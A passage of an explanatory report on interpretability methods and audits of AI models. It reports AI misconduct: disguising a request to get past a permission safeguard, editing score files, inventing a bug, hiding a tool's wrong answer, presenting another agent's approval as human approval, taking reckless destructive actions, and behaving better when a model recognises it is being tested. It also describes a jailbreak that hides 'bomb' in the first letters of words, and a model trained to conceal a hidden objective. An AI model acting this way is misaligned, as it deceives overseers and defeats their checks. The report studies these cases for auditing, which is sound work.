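The researchers chose the prompts behind the one-quarter estimate and judged for themselves whether the insight was satisfying. They also acknowledge that their published examples are a biased sample. Even a successful graph covers only a small part of what happens on its prompt. If, for illustration, each successful graph explained 40% of the computation and the others explained nothing, the method would account for 10% of the computation on the prompts they tried, and an unknown share of what Claude does for its users.

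To estimate how common a mechanism is, researchers would have to draw prompts at random, decide beforehand what counts as finding it, and report every failure. They would also need to know how often the method misses a mechanism that is present, which is why the poems without visible planning are hard to interpret.

### Where fixed attention hides the decisive step

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which the graphs were essentially useless because the method takes the attention weights as given. One begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", after which Claude predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but omits why Claude attended to it, which is that it followed "Aunt". That is the essential step in induction. The 2021 framework could explain that step in a small model, so the newer method does worse in this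 respect.

Attribution graphs have the same problem with multiple-choice questions. When a user asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865, Claude correctly chose B. The main path in the graph starts from a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues searched further and found three features that seem to mark the correct option. They showed through interventions that these features were important, but could only conjecture how Claude uses them to direct its attention.

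Freezing attention during an intervention can also lead to wrong conclusions about what features do. In one jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asks how to make one. Claude spells out the word and starts to comply, then refuses at the beginning of its next sentence. The researchers switched off features for the start of a new sentence. Claude continued to comply when attention was free to change, but when attention was frozen, it mostly refused without first writing "However".

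### Error nodes, inactive features and oversized graphs

Error nodes, which stand for what the CLT misses, dominate a graph when the prompt is unusual. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asked for password-stealing software in a message full of erratic capitals and misspellings, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell which part of the request triggered the refusal.

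Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but a feature can also matter because it is inactive. To explain why Claude invents an answer, for example, one has to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features. Millions of features are inactive on any token, too many to inspect in practice. The researchers found the "can't answer" circuit by comparing the Jordan and Batkin questions, but this method works only if someone can think of a suitable pair of prompts.

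The jailbreak raised a similar question about why Claude did not refuse as soon as it had spelled out "BOMB". The graphs couldn't explain this. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that Claude had not yet connected the word with the request to make a bomb. Activating a feature for making bombs at that point, at ten times its later strength, could cause an immediate refusal. This supports the guess, but the researchers got the idea by comparing several graphs, not from a link in any of them.

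The graphs can also be too large to read, often containing hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links even after pruning. A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes but usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, and more time for experiments. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method had not been scaled beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. Each graph also explains only one output token, but the reasoning behind a long answer may extend over several paragraphs, with no single decisive token.

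### Attributing attention to pairs of features

To fill the gap left by fixed attention, Ameisen and colleagues proposed dividing each attention score among pairs of features. If the residual stream vectors at the attending position and at the position it might attend to are each roughly a sum of feature directions, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

contribution of a pair = aₛ × aₜ × (dₛᵀ W_QK dₜ)

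Here aₛ and dₛ are the strength and direction of a feature at the attending position, aₜ and dₜ are those of a feature at the other position, and W_QK is the head's matrix for attention scores. The table applies this to the question about World War II, using invented features and numbers for a head that attends from the end of the prompt to option B.

| Feature at the end of the prompt | Feature at option B | Strengths | Weight | Contribution |
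|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer letter comes next | Correct answer | 2 × 3 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| An answer letter comes next | Item in a list | 2 × 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Text about history | Correct answer | 1 × 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Text about history | Item in a list | 1 × 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | 6.5 |

Options A and C lack the "correct answer" feature, so each scores 0.8. If there were no other tokens, softmax would give option B 99% of the attention, and the top row of the table would show why. Researchers would still have to trace what activated the "correct answer" feature on 1945.

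The main drawback is the number of feature pairs to consider. If two tokens each have 235 active features, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single head could involve about 55,000 pairs for those two tokens alone. Ameisen and colleagues also warned that several heads may share one behaviour, so studying them separately could mislead. They suggested training a sparse replacement for the attention layers, as transcoders replace the MLP blocks. Neuronpedia's newer tool traces attention, but two extensions of attribution graphs to images in 2026 still kept the attention weights fixed.

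### Graphs for models that read or draw images

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model that accepts images as well as text. They trained a separate transcoder for each of its 34 language-model layers, using ordinary text, captioned images and questions about images. An image reaches these layers as 256 tokens that don't correspond to words, so the researchers couldn't interpret a feature on them just by reading text. They estimated which region of the image each token represents by applying attention rollout to the model's image encoder.

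Yang and colleagues found that features combining visual appearance and meaning emerged only in the higher layers. Their case studies include visual arithmetic, a hallucination about six fingers and an association between Mars and the Space Shuttle. However, they ran their interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, and judged the changes in its predictions qualitatively. A successful intervention confirms how this modified model works, but is weaker evidence about Gemma itself. People also had to interpret and group the features by hand.

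In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extended the method to diffusion transformers, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. They mainly studied FLUX.1[schnell], run with four denoising steps. The inputs to its MLP blocks change from step to step, so each transcoder also receives the step as an input. Without this, the transcoders for the text part of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

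The diffusion study used a more careful procedure than the Claude case studies in two ways. Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. For ten experiments, annotators compared images generated with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which. Five of these experiments had three annotators, whose agreement (Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was between 0.71 and 0.80.

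One experiment tested ways to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that merely tended to be active at the same time. This suggests that the links in the graph carry useful information beyond which features occur together. The colour result also held for another version of FLUX.1, and a model from a different family showed an effect in the same direction.

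Each of these graphs explains only one feature at one position and one step, not a whole picture. The case studies use transcoders for only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks, and building a graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 chip. A typical graph still has roughly 400 nodes after pruning and merging the same feature across positions, so these graphs, like earlier ones, are hard to read.

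### Having language models label the graphs

In August 2026, Patel and colleagues tried to reduce this work by having OpenAI's GPT-5 mini group the features. The model proposes groups based on descriptions of the 50 most influential features, sorts the remaining features into them, then merges or removes groups that aren't useful. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

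The results were compared with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated a feature in the group.

| Who formed the groups | Correct feature found | Correct texts found |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
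| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test probably favours GPT-5 mini, because the model groups features by comparing their written descriptions and the test also matches descriptions. People may group features that look different but have the same effect in a graph. The text test is fairer, and GPT-5 mini and people did about equally well on it.

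GPT-5 mini found no intermediate place for three of the questions about capitals, although the pruned graph contained a suitable feature for two of them. When Patel and colleagues suppressed the groups it did find, the probability of the correct capital fell. Doubling the groups' strength, a gentler intervention than the large multiples used on Claude, raised it.

The search through 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text was less productive. A language model selected ten for people to review, and the reviewers found two interesting. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many features for rivers are active although the text mentions no water. Gemma's continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so Patel and colleagues suggest that it had planned ahead. But the features might be active only because highways often follow rivers. Suppressing the river features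 and checking whether the river disappears from the continuation, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", would help distinguish these explanations.

The automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic, where the explanation depends on distinguishing "ends in 5" from "is near 92". GPT-5 mini also had no information about a feature's layer, position in the prompt or links to other features. Automatic labelling makes it practical to examine many graphs, but it can't recover a step that the graph omits, such as the reason Claude attended to "Sally".

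In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, released the previous October, when the leading deployed system was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

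## Interpretability in the assessment of deployed models

Attribution graphs explain an output that someone has already seen, but a developer about to release a model needs to know about faults that nobody has noticed. To test whether examining a model's internals helps find such faults, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about but the people searching for it do not.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model that reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, share certain biases. They then trained it to exploit those biases and to conceal this objective from users. Gurnee and colleagues later reused the model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which gives preferences for recipes with chocolate and for answers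 that recommend bottled water as examples of the biases.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three that could inspect its weights and search its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the training data.

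The audit shows that access matters, but not how much interpretability contributed to the teams' success. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and a document in that data about the biases of reward models is a strong clue. A fairer test of interpretability would give one team the weights without the data. Most customers and regulators, like the fourth team, have access to neither.

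### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Six months later, Anthropic used similar tools on a model it was about to sell. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) has a long section on "white-box" investigations, which use a model's weights or activations. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. Much of the section concerns evaluation awareness, or signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

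Researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's features at different stages of training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that features related to evaluations became more active as training went on. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, such features were also active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

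Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness influences some of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. The original test results alone could not have shown this. Anthropic still released the model, and the publication Transformer notes that, with the features suppressed, it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

### Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

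By 2026, Anthropic was also using features to monitor a model, Claude Mythos Preview, during training. According to the *White-Box Interpretability* part of an outside summary of the model's system card, researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and looked for features related to deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

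The most serious findings in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* concerned versions of the model earlier than the one Anthropic released. In one episode, a safeguard stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes. Anthropic took this to mean that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their outputs and written reasoning left this unclear. It said such actions were very rare.

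The features alone can't fully support this conclusion. As Templeton and colleagues had cautioned about features for lying, a feature for manipulation doesn't show that the model intends to manipulate anyone, since it might be active because the transcript contains manipulation. The attempt to disguise the request was also visible in the transcript, so the features helped researchers interpret this misconduct but weren't needed to discover it.

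White-box analysis also produced an estimate of how often the model privately considered that it might be in a test. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unsigned wiki page, quotes the card's figure of about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. This suggests that researchers who search only for explicit remarks will underestimate evaluation awareness. The estimate's reliability depends on how accurately the features detect this awareness.

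Interpretability came closest to a deployment decision when Anthropic prepared Mythos Preview for internal use. Before staff could use the model in tools that act on their behalf, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for safety tests, and the testing team included interpretability researchers (outside summary, *Section 4a*). The summary's *Overview* attributes the restrictions on the public release to the model's skill at cyberattacks, which is mainly a finding about capability and doesn't require looking inside the model.

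Anthropic repeated the white-box analysis for Claude Opus 4.7. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic still released Fable 5, the model's general-access counterpart. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 summarised its risk mainly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

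### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Checking this text for signs of deception is easier than inspecting activations, because it doesn't require access to the model's weights and anyone can understand the evidence. OpenAI checked GPT-5's reasoning this way in August 2025 and reported signs of deception in 2.1% of reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for its earlier model o3.

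A model's written reasoning is part of its output and can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by a method that did not appear in its attribution graph. Searching the written reasoning also misses anything the model computes without writing it down.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (January 2026) describes probes that read Gemini's activations to detect people trying to misuse it, for example for cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google now runs on publicly available versions of Gemini. The probes look for dangerous requests, not for hidden objectives. This approach fits the team's advice to try simple methods first.

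### The Jacobian lens

SAEs take a great deal of training, and someone has to name their features. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to read activations that takes less work and produces a list of words directly. It was designed to find "verbalizable" representations, which could lead the model to output a particular word later, even if it isn't about to do so now.

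Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts with a vector in the residual stream at some layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number of one vector changes each number of another. The researchers calculated how changes at the chosen layer affect the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final-layer vector) / ∂(vector at the chosen layer)

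To read an activation h, they multiply it by this average and convert the result into token scores in the usual way:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J h))

The words with the highest scores form the readout. An older technique, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer. The assumption works reasonably well in late layers but often gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

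Averaging over prompts matters because a direction's effect can vary between prompts. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 prompts, a direction representing spiders raises the logit of "8" by 3 in ten prompts about legs and the logit of "spider" by 1 in 400 others. The average increases over the whole set are 0.03 for "8" and 0.4 for "spider", so the lens shows "spider" even on a prompt where the model is about to answer "8".

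Each token has its own J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the activation variance at any layer. Some neuroscientists propose that the brain has a "global workspace", a small shared store that many specialised processes can read from. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space works in a similar way, but its value for auditing doesn't depend on that comparison.

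### Exchanging one concept for another

The main test used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, strengths of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" would become 0.5 and 3. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

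On 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The exchange reuses strengths already present in the activation, so it changes the activation less than the large multiples used in many attribution graph experiments and gives better evidence of how the model normally works.

The model seems to use "spider" to work out the number, because exchanging the concepts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers. If the "ant" vector already contained some of the answer "6", both exchanges should work at the same depth.

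The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the direction's variance. The table gives the results for 90 questions.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
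|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separate direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space part therefore had most of the effect on the answer, and most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space in later layers.

Many tasks bypass the J-space, which limits its use for audits. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They warn that a well-practised undesirable behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient. The lens also has trouble with concepts that aren't single tokens, and some of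 its readouts make no sense to people.

### What the lens adds to an audit

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model with the hidden objective. At the start of the model's answers, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the objective, and the logit lens did not show either word for the model with the objective. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have to notice them in a list made up mostly of words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

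Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens readouts contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". But these words were already common once the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it practised cheating in reinforcement learning. The lens may therefore detect a subject that training has made prominent, as well as an intention to act on it.

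The examples closest to real use come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026.

| What the model did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Invented a software bug after failing to find a real one | "panic", then "fake" |
| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong answer without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
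| Presented approval from another AI agent as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In each case, the transcript already showed the misconduct. The readouts make an honest mistake a less likely explanation, which could affect how a developer responds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the edited scores as an example of catching the model in the act. It does not claim that the lens changed the decision to release Opus 4.6.

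The blackmail test is a better demonstration, because it revealed behaviour that did not appear in the ordinary test. In the scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

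With the vectors removed, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. This agrees with the earlier steering experiments on the same model, although those used SAE features. The model still refused in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour. The 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, where the model's activations would be intact and such situations would be rare.

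Researchers can't read every transcript by hand, so Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an AI agent that investigates transcripts. The agent assessed 18 claims about six transcripts of Opus 4.6. On four transcripts, it did about as well with the lens as with natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions. On the other two, it did considerably worse with the lens. The reference answers came from earlier work with NLAs, so the comparison favours NLAs and depends on those answers being right. According to a post by Viswanath, Nanda did not trust NLAs enough to be confident in those answers.

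Anthropic has also used these ideas in training. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. On a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, though nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Words related to ethics also became more common in its readouts. When the researchers removed the vectors for those words, the score rose back to 0.22, so the words contributed to the improvement. Still, if developers train models in ways that fill the J-space with words like "honest", those words will be less reassuring when they appear in a later audit.

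### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders can test the lens much more easily than Anthropic's findings about Claude. Anthropic released code and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration for open models. It also invited commentaries, published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda's contribution includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he distinguishes the J-space from whatever space the model uses for this kind of thinking, which the J-space may only approximate.

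*Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* reports that researchers have replicated many of the key results on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues had studied only large commercial models and did not know whether small ones have a comparable J-space, so the failure may show a limit of the method without contradicting their results.

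Viswanath's experiments show why an auditor shouldn't rely on the lens alone. He split concepts into their J-space part and the remainder, then inserted only the remainder into a model's activations. The model never named the concept when asked what had been inserted, but an NLA identified it nearly every time. The insertion also made the concept's token far more probable. Information outside the J-space can therefore influence a model's output even when the model doesn't report it.

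None of this confirms what Anthropic found in Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. An outsider would need the weights, the SAEs and often an unreleased version of the model to repeat those analyses. Anthropic also chose which episodes to publish and sells the models it was assessing. The findings may still be true, and several are unflattering to the company. But Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2019 that a developer can train a model to produce misleading attention maps, and outsiders can't rule out similar problems when only the developer has access to the model's internals.

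The 2025 audit suggests a way to improve on this. A developer could plant faults in copies of a new model, give outside teams the weights but not the training data, and publish how many faults the teams found and missed. The success rate would help others judge what it means when the same teams find no faults in the real model.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, when Anthropic's most capable generally available model was Claude Fable 5.

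## How far each method trailed deployed models

Interpretability researchers have studied models ranging from two-layer networks with no practical use to models that their employers were about to sell. How far the research trailed deployed models therefore depends on the study. It also depends on whether one measures the time since the studied model's release (calendar lag), the distance between that model and the best one in use when the study appeared (capability gap), or the share of the model that the method explains (coverage).

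For models up to 2022, the capability gap can be expressed as a ratio of parameter counts. Developers of the leading models then mostly stopped disclosing those counts, so from GPT-4 on, the gaps below are differences on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, points out that an ECI score is abstract on its own. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, then by about 15 points a year until December 2025.

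### The studies and the models in use

| Work and date | Model studied and size | Model released | Leading deployed system | Calendar lag | Capability gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention figures, June 2017 | Translation transformer, up to 213 million parameters | June 2017 | Google Translate, undisclosed | None | Unknown | Not measured |
| Attention in BERT, June 2019 | BERT-base, 110 million | October 2018 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 8 months | 14-fold | Not measured |
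| Mathematical framework, 22 December 2021 | Two-layer models, about 80 million | Never | GPT-3, 175 billion | Undefined | 2,100-fold | Attention heads only |
| Induction heads, March 2022 | 34 models, up to 13 billion | Never | InstructGPT, 175 billion | Undefined | 13-fold for the largest | Almost all in-context learning, in small attention-only models |
| Indirect object circuit, November 2022 | GPT-2 small, 117 million | February 2019 | GPT-3.5, undisclosed | 45 months | 1,500-fold, against InstructGPT | 87% of the score on one task |
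| One-layer autoencoder, October 2023 | One-layer model, 512 MLP neurons | Never | GPT-4, undisclosed | Undefined | No score for the small model | 79% of the MLP block's contribution |
| Autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | Undisclosed | 29 February 2024 | GPT-4o, undisclosed | Under 3 months | 8.6 points | At least 65% of the variance at one layer |
| Autoencoder on GPT-4, June 2024 | Undisclosed | 14 March 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, undisclosed | 15 months | 6.5 points | Equivalent to a tenth of the training compute |
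| Attribution graphs, 27 March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, undisclosed | 22 October 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, undisclosed | 5 months | 16.7 points | Insight into about a quarter of prompts tried |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessment, September 2025 | Undisclosed | 29 September 2025 | GPT-5, undisclosed | None | 3.6 points | Not measured |
| Jacobian lens, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, undisclosed | 29 September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, undisclosed | 9 months | About 17 points, extrapolated | At most 10% of the variance at any layer |
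| Lens audit of Claude Opus 4.6, July 2026 | Undisclosed | February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, undisclosed | 5 months | No score | Selected episodes |

Some of these entries need caveats. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, but Epoch AI dates the release of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to November, so the public could not yet use that version when Clark and colleagues published their study of BERT. The ECI scores are estimates, and the ranges for Claude 3 Sonnet (106 to 123) and GPT-4o (118 to 131) overlap, so the 8.6-point gap between them is very uncertain.

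The 17-point gap for the Jacobian lens is based on the assumption that the best score kept rising at the same rate after Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025. At that rate, the best score would be about 164 in July 2026, compared with 146 for Sonnet 4.5.

The size gap between a studied model and a deployed one can depend on which parameters are counted. In each two-layer model studied by Elhage and colleagues, about 77 million weights only convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits, while the attention heads have 4.7 million. GPT-3 has about 2,100 times as many parameters as the whole model and 37,000 times as many as its attention heads. It also has 48 times as many layers.

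### GPT-2 small, November 2022

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in February 2019, 45 months before Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect objects. When they published it, the best deployed model was GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed. The closest substitute is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, with 175 billion parameters:

175,000 million ÷ 117 million ≈ 1,496

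The circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on its task, with the MLP blocks left intact. Its overall coverage also depends on how often the model completes such sentences, which nobody has measured. If it were one token in 10,000, the circuit would account for 0.0087% of the model's predictions, and less after subtracting what the MLP blocks do.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict an error, and this kind of finding could become a warning to users. But by then, probably few people depended on a small model from 2019.

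Most of the 45-month lag came from the choice of GPT-2 small, not from the time the research took. EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, in April 2022. If Wang and colleagues had used it, the calendar lag would have been seven months and the capability gap about ninefold. But each run would have taken about 170 times as much compute, and their work required many thousands of runs. GPT-2 small was convenient, and they wanted to find out whether anyone could trace such a circuit at all.

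Within about a year, DeepMind researchers applied the method to Chinchilla, a far larger model. Chinchilla's ECI score is 111, about 15 points below GPT-4's.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku on 22 October 2024. Ameisen and colleagues published their method 156 days later, on 27 March 2025. Google had just introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the capability gap was

144.03 − 127.33 = 16.7 points

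Epoch AI dates its Gemini entry to 9 April. If that date rules Gemini out, the leading model was OpenAI's o1 and the gap was 15.0 points, so whether Gemini counts makes little difference.

More than half of the gap existed on the day Anthropic released Haiku. The best deployed model that day, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.4, 9.1 points more than Haiku. The other 7.6 points came from progress during the five months before the study appeared, and only this part could have been reduced by a shorter study.

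At the recent rate of 15.5 points a year, 16.7 points is about 13 months of progress. The first deployed model to score higher than Haiku was GPT-4o, in May 2024, ten months before the study. By either measure, the lag is at least twice the five months suggested by Haiku's release date.

Anthropic also had a much stronger model of its own, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released on 24 February and which scored 141.6. A study of that model with the same publication date would have had a calendar lag of one month and a capability gap of 2.4 points. But training a cross-layer transcoder takes time and a lot of compute, so choosing the smaller and older model was sensible.

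The evidence for coverage is the weakest in this row. The researchers estimated that they gained insight on a quarter of the prompts, but they chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves. The published cases include a diagnosis of one hallucination but no repair.

### Whether the lags shrank

Nine of the twelve rows have a calendar lag. The median lag is eight months for the three studies up to 2022 and five months for the six from 2024 on. With only nine studies, a difference this small does not establish a trend. But developers now sometimes publish evidence from inside a model on the day they release the model, which did not happen with GPT-3 or GPT-4.

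The capability gap shows no steady trend either. It was 8.6 points in May 2024, 6.5 in June 2024, 16.7 in March 2025, 3.6 in September 2025 and perhaps 17 in July 2026. The gap was small when a study used a developer's best or nearly best model and large when it used a cheaper or older one.

A ratio of parameters can't be compared with a difference in ECI points, so the table doesn't show whether the gap in 2025 was smaller than the gap in 2021. The time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR covers both periods. It is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI reproduces METR estimates of about 2 seconds for GPT-2 XL (which is larger than GPT-2 small), 36 seconds for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. The leading model's horizon was therefore at least 15 times as long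 as the studied model's in late 2022, and about 1.1 times as long in September 2025. But this comparison overstates the change, because it uses the most outdated model in the table and one of the most current.

The coverage figures have no common scale. The circuit's 87% is a share of one task, the one-layer autoencoder's 79% is a share of one block's usefulness, and Claude 3 Sonnet's 65% is a share of the variance at one layer. The lower figure for Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't mean that coverage fell, since it concerns a commercial model, while the circuit's 87% concerns a single kind of sentence.

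In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Those figures would put coverage at about 3%. However, almost two thirds of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, which leaves about 12 million, or 1.2%. The billion is a guess, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

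Practical use has grown more clearly. The work in the table up to 2022 led to no reported decisions about deployed systems. By 2026, Google was running probes on public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic was using features to monitor a model during training. Probes are much simpler than circuits or attribution graphs, so part of this progress came from setting easier goals.

### Toy models, convenience and access

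Researchers built three of the models in the table for study and never released them, so these have no calendar lag. Counting their lag as zero would make a one-layer transformer look more up to date than Claude 3 Sonnet. A fairer measure for a toy model is the time until the same method works on a commercial one. Sparse autoencoders took seven months, from the one-layer model in October 2023 to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model within three months of the framework paper, although they ran no ablations on it.

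Every study in the table since 2024 comes from the company that made the model it examined. Situational Intelligence's *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) notes that most widely deployed models give outsiders at best the log-probabilities of output tokens. Outsiders therefore have to study open models and argue that closed ones work the same way.

Anthropic can study its own models before release, so its lag can be negative. It used the Jacobian lens on Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026, but published the results in July. It also examined Mythos Preview during training. The capability gap for Mythos Preview can't be calculated from Anthropic's own figures, because Anthropic uses an altered version of the ECI with many internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the *Epoch AI* entry in an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system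 card.

Limited access to deployed models doesn't fully explain why outside researchers studied weaker ones. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released on 20 January 2025, was only 3 points behind o1. In the same month, Wu and colleagues tested steering on Gemma 2 models, the larger of which was 23 points behind. They needed models with ready-made autoencoders, which *Gemma Scope* provided.

The two *Gemma Scope* collections allow the fairest comparison over time because both have the same developer, type of tool and largest model size.

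| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 31 July 2024 | 19 December 2025 |
| Largest model | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Model released | 24 June 2024 | 12 March 2025 |
| Calendar lag | 5 weeks | 9 months |
| Best deployed model | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Capability gap | 10.1 points | 23.3 points |
| Time since a deployed model first scored higher | 17 months | 19 months |
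| Layers of the largest model with autoencoders | Some | All |

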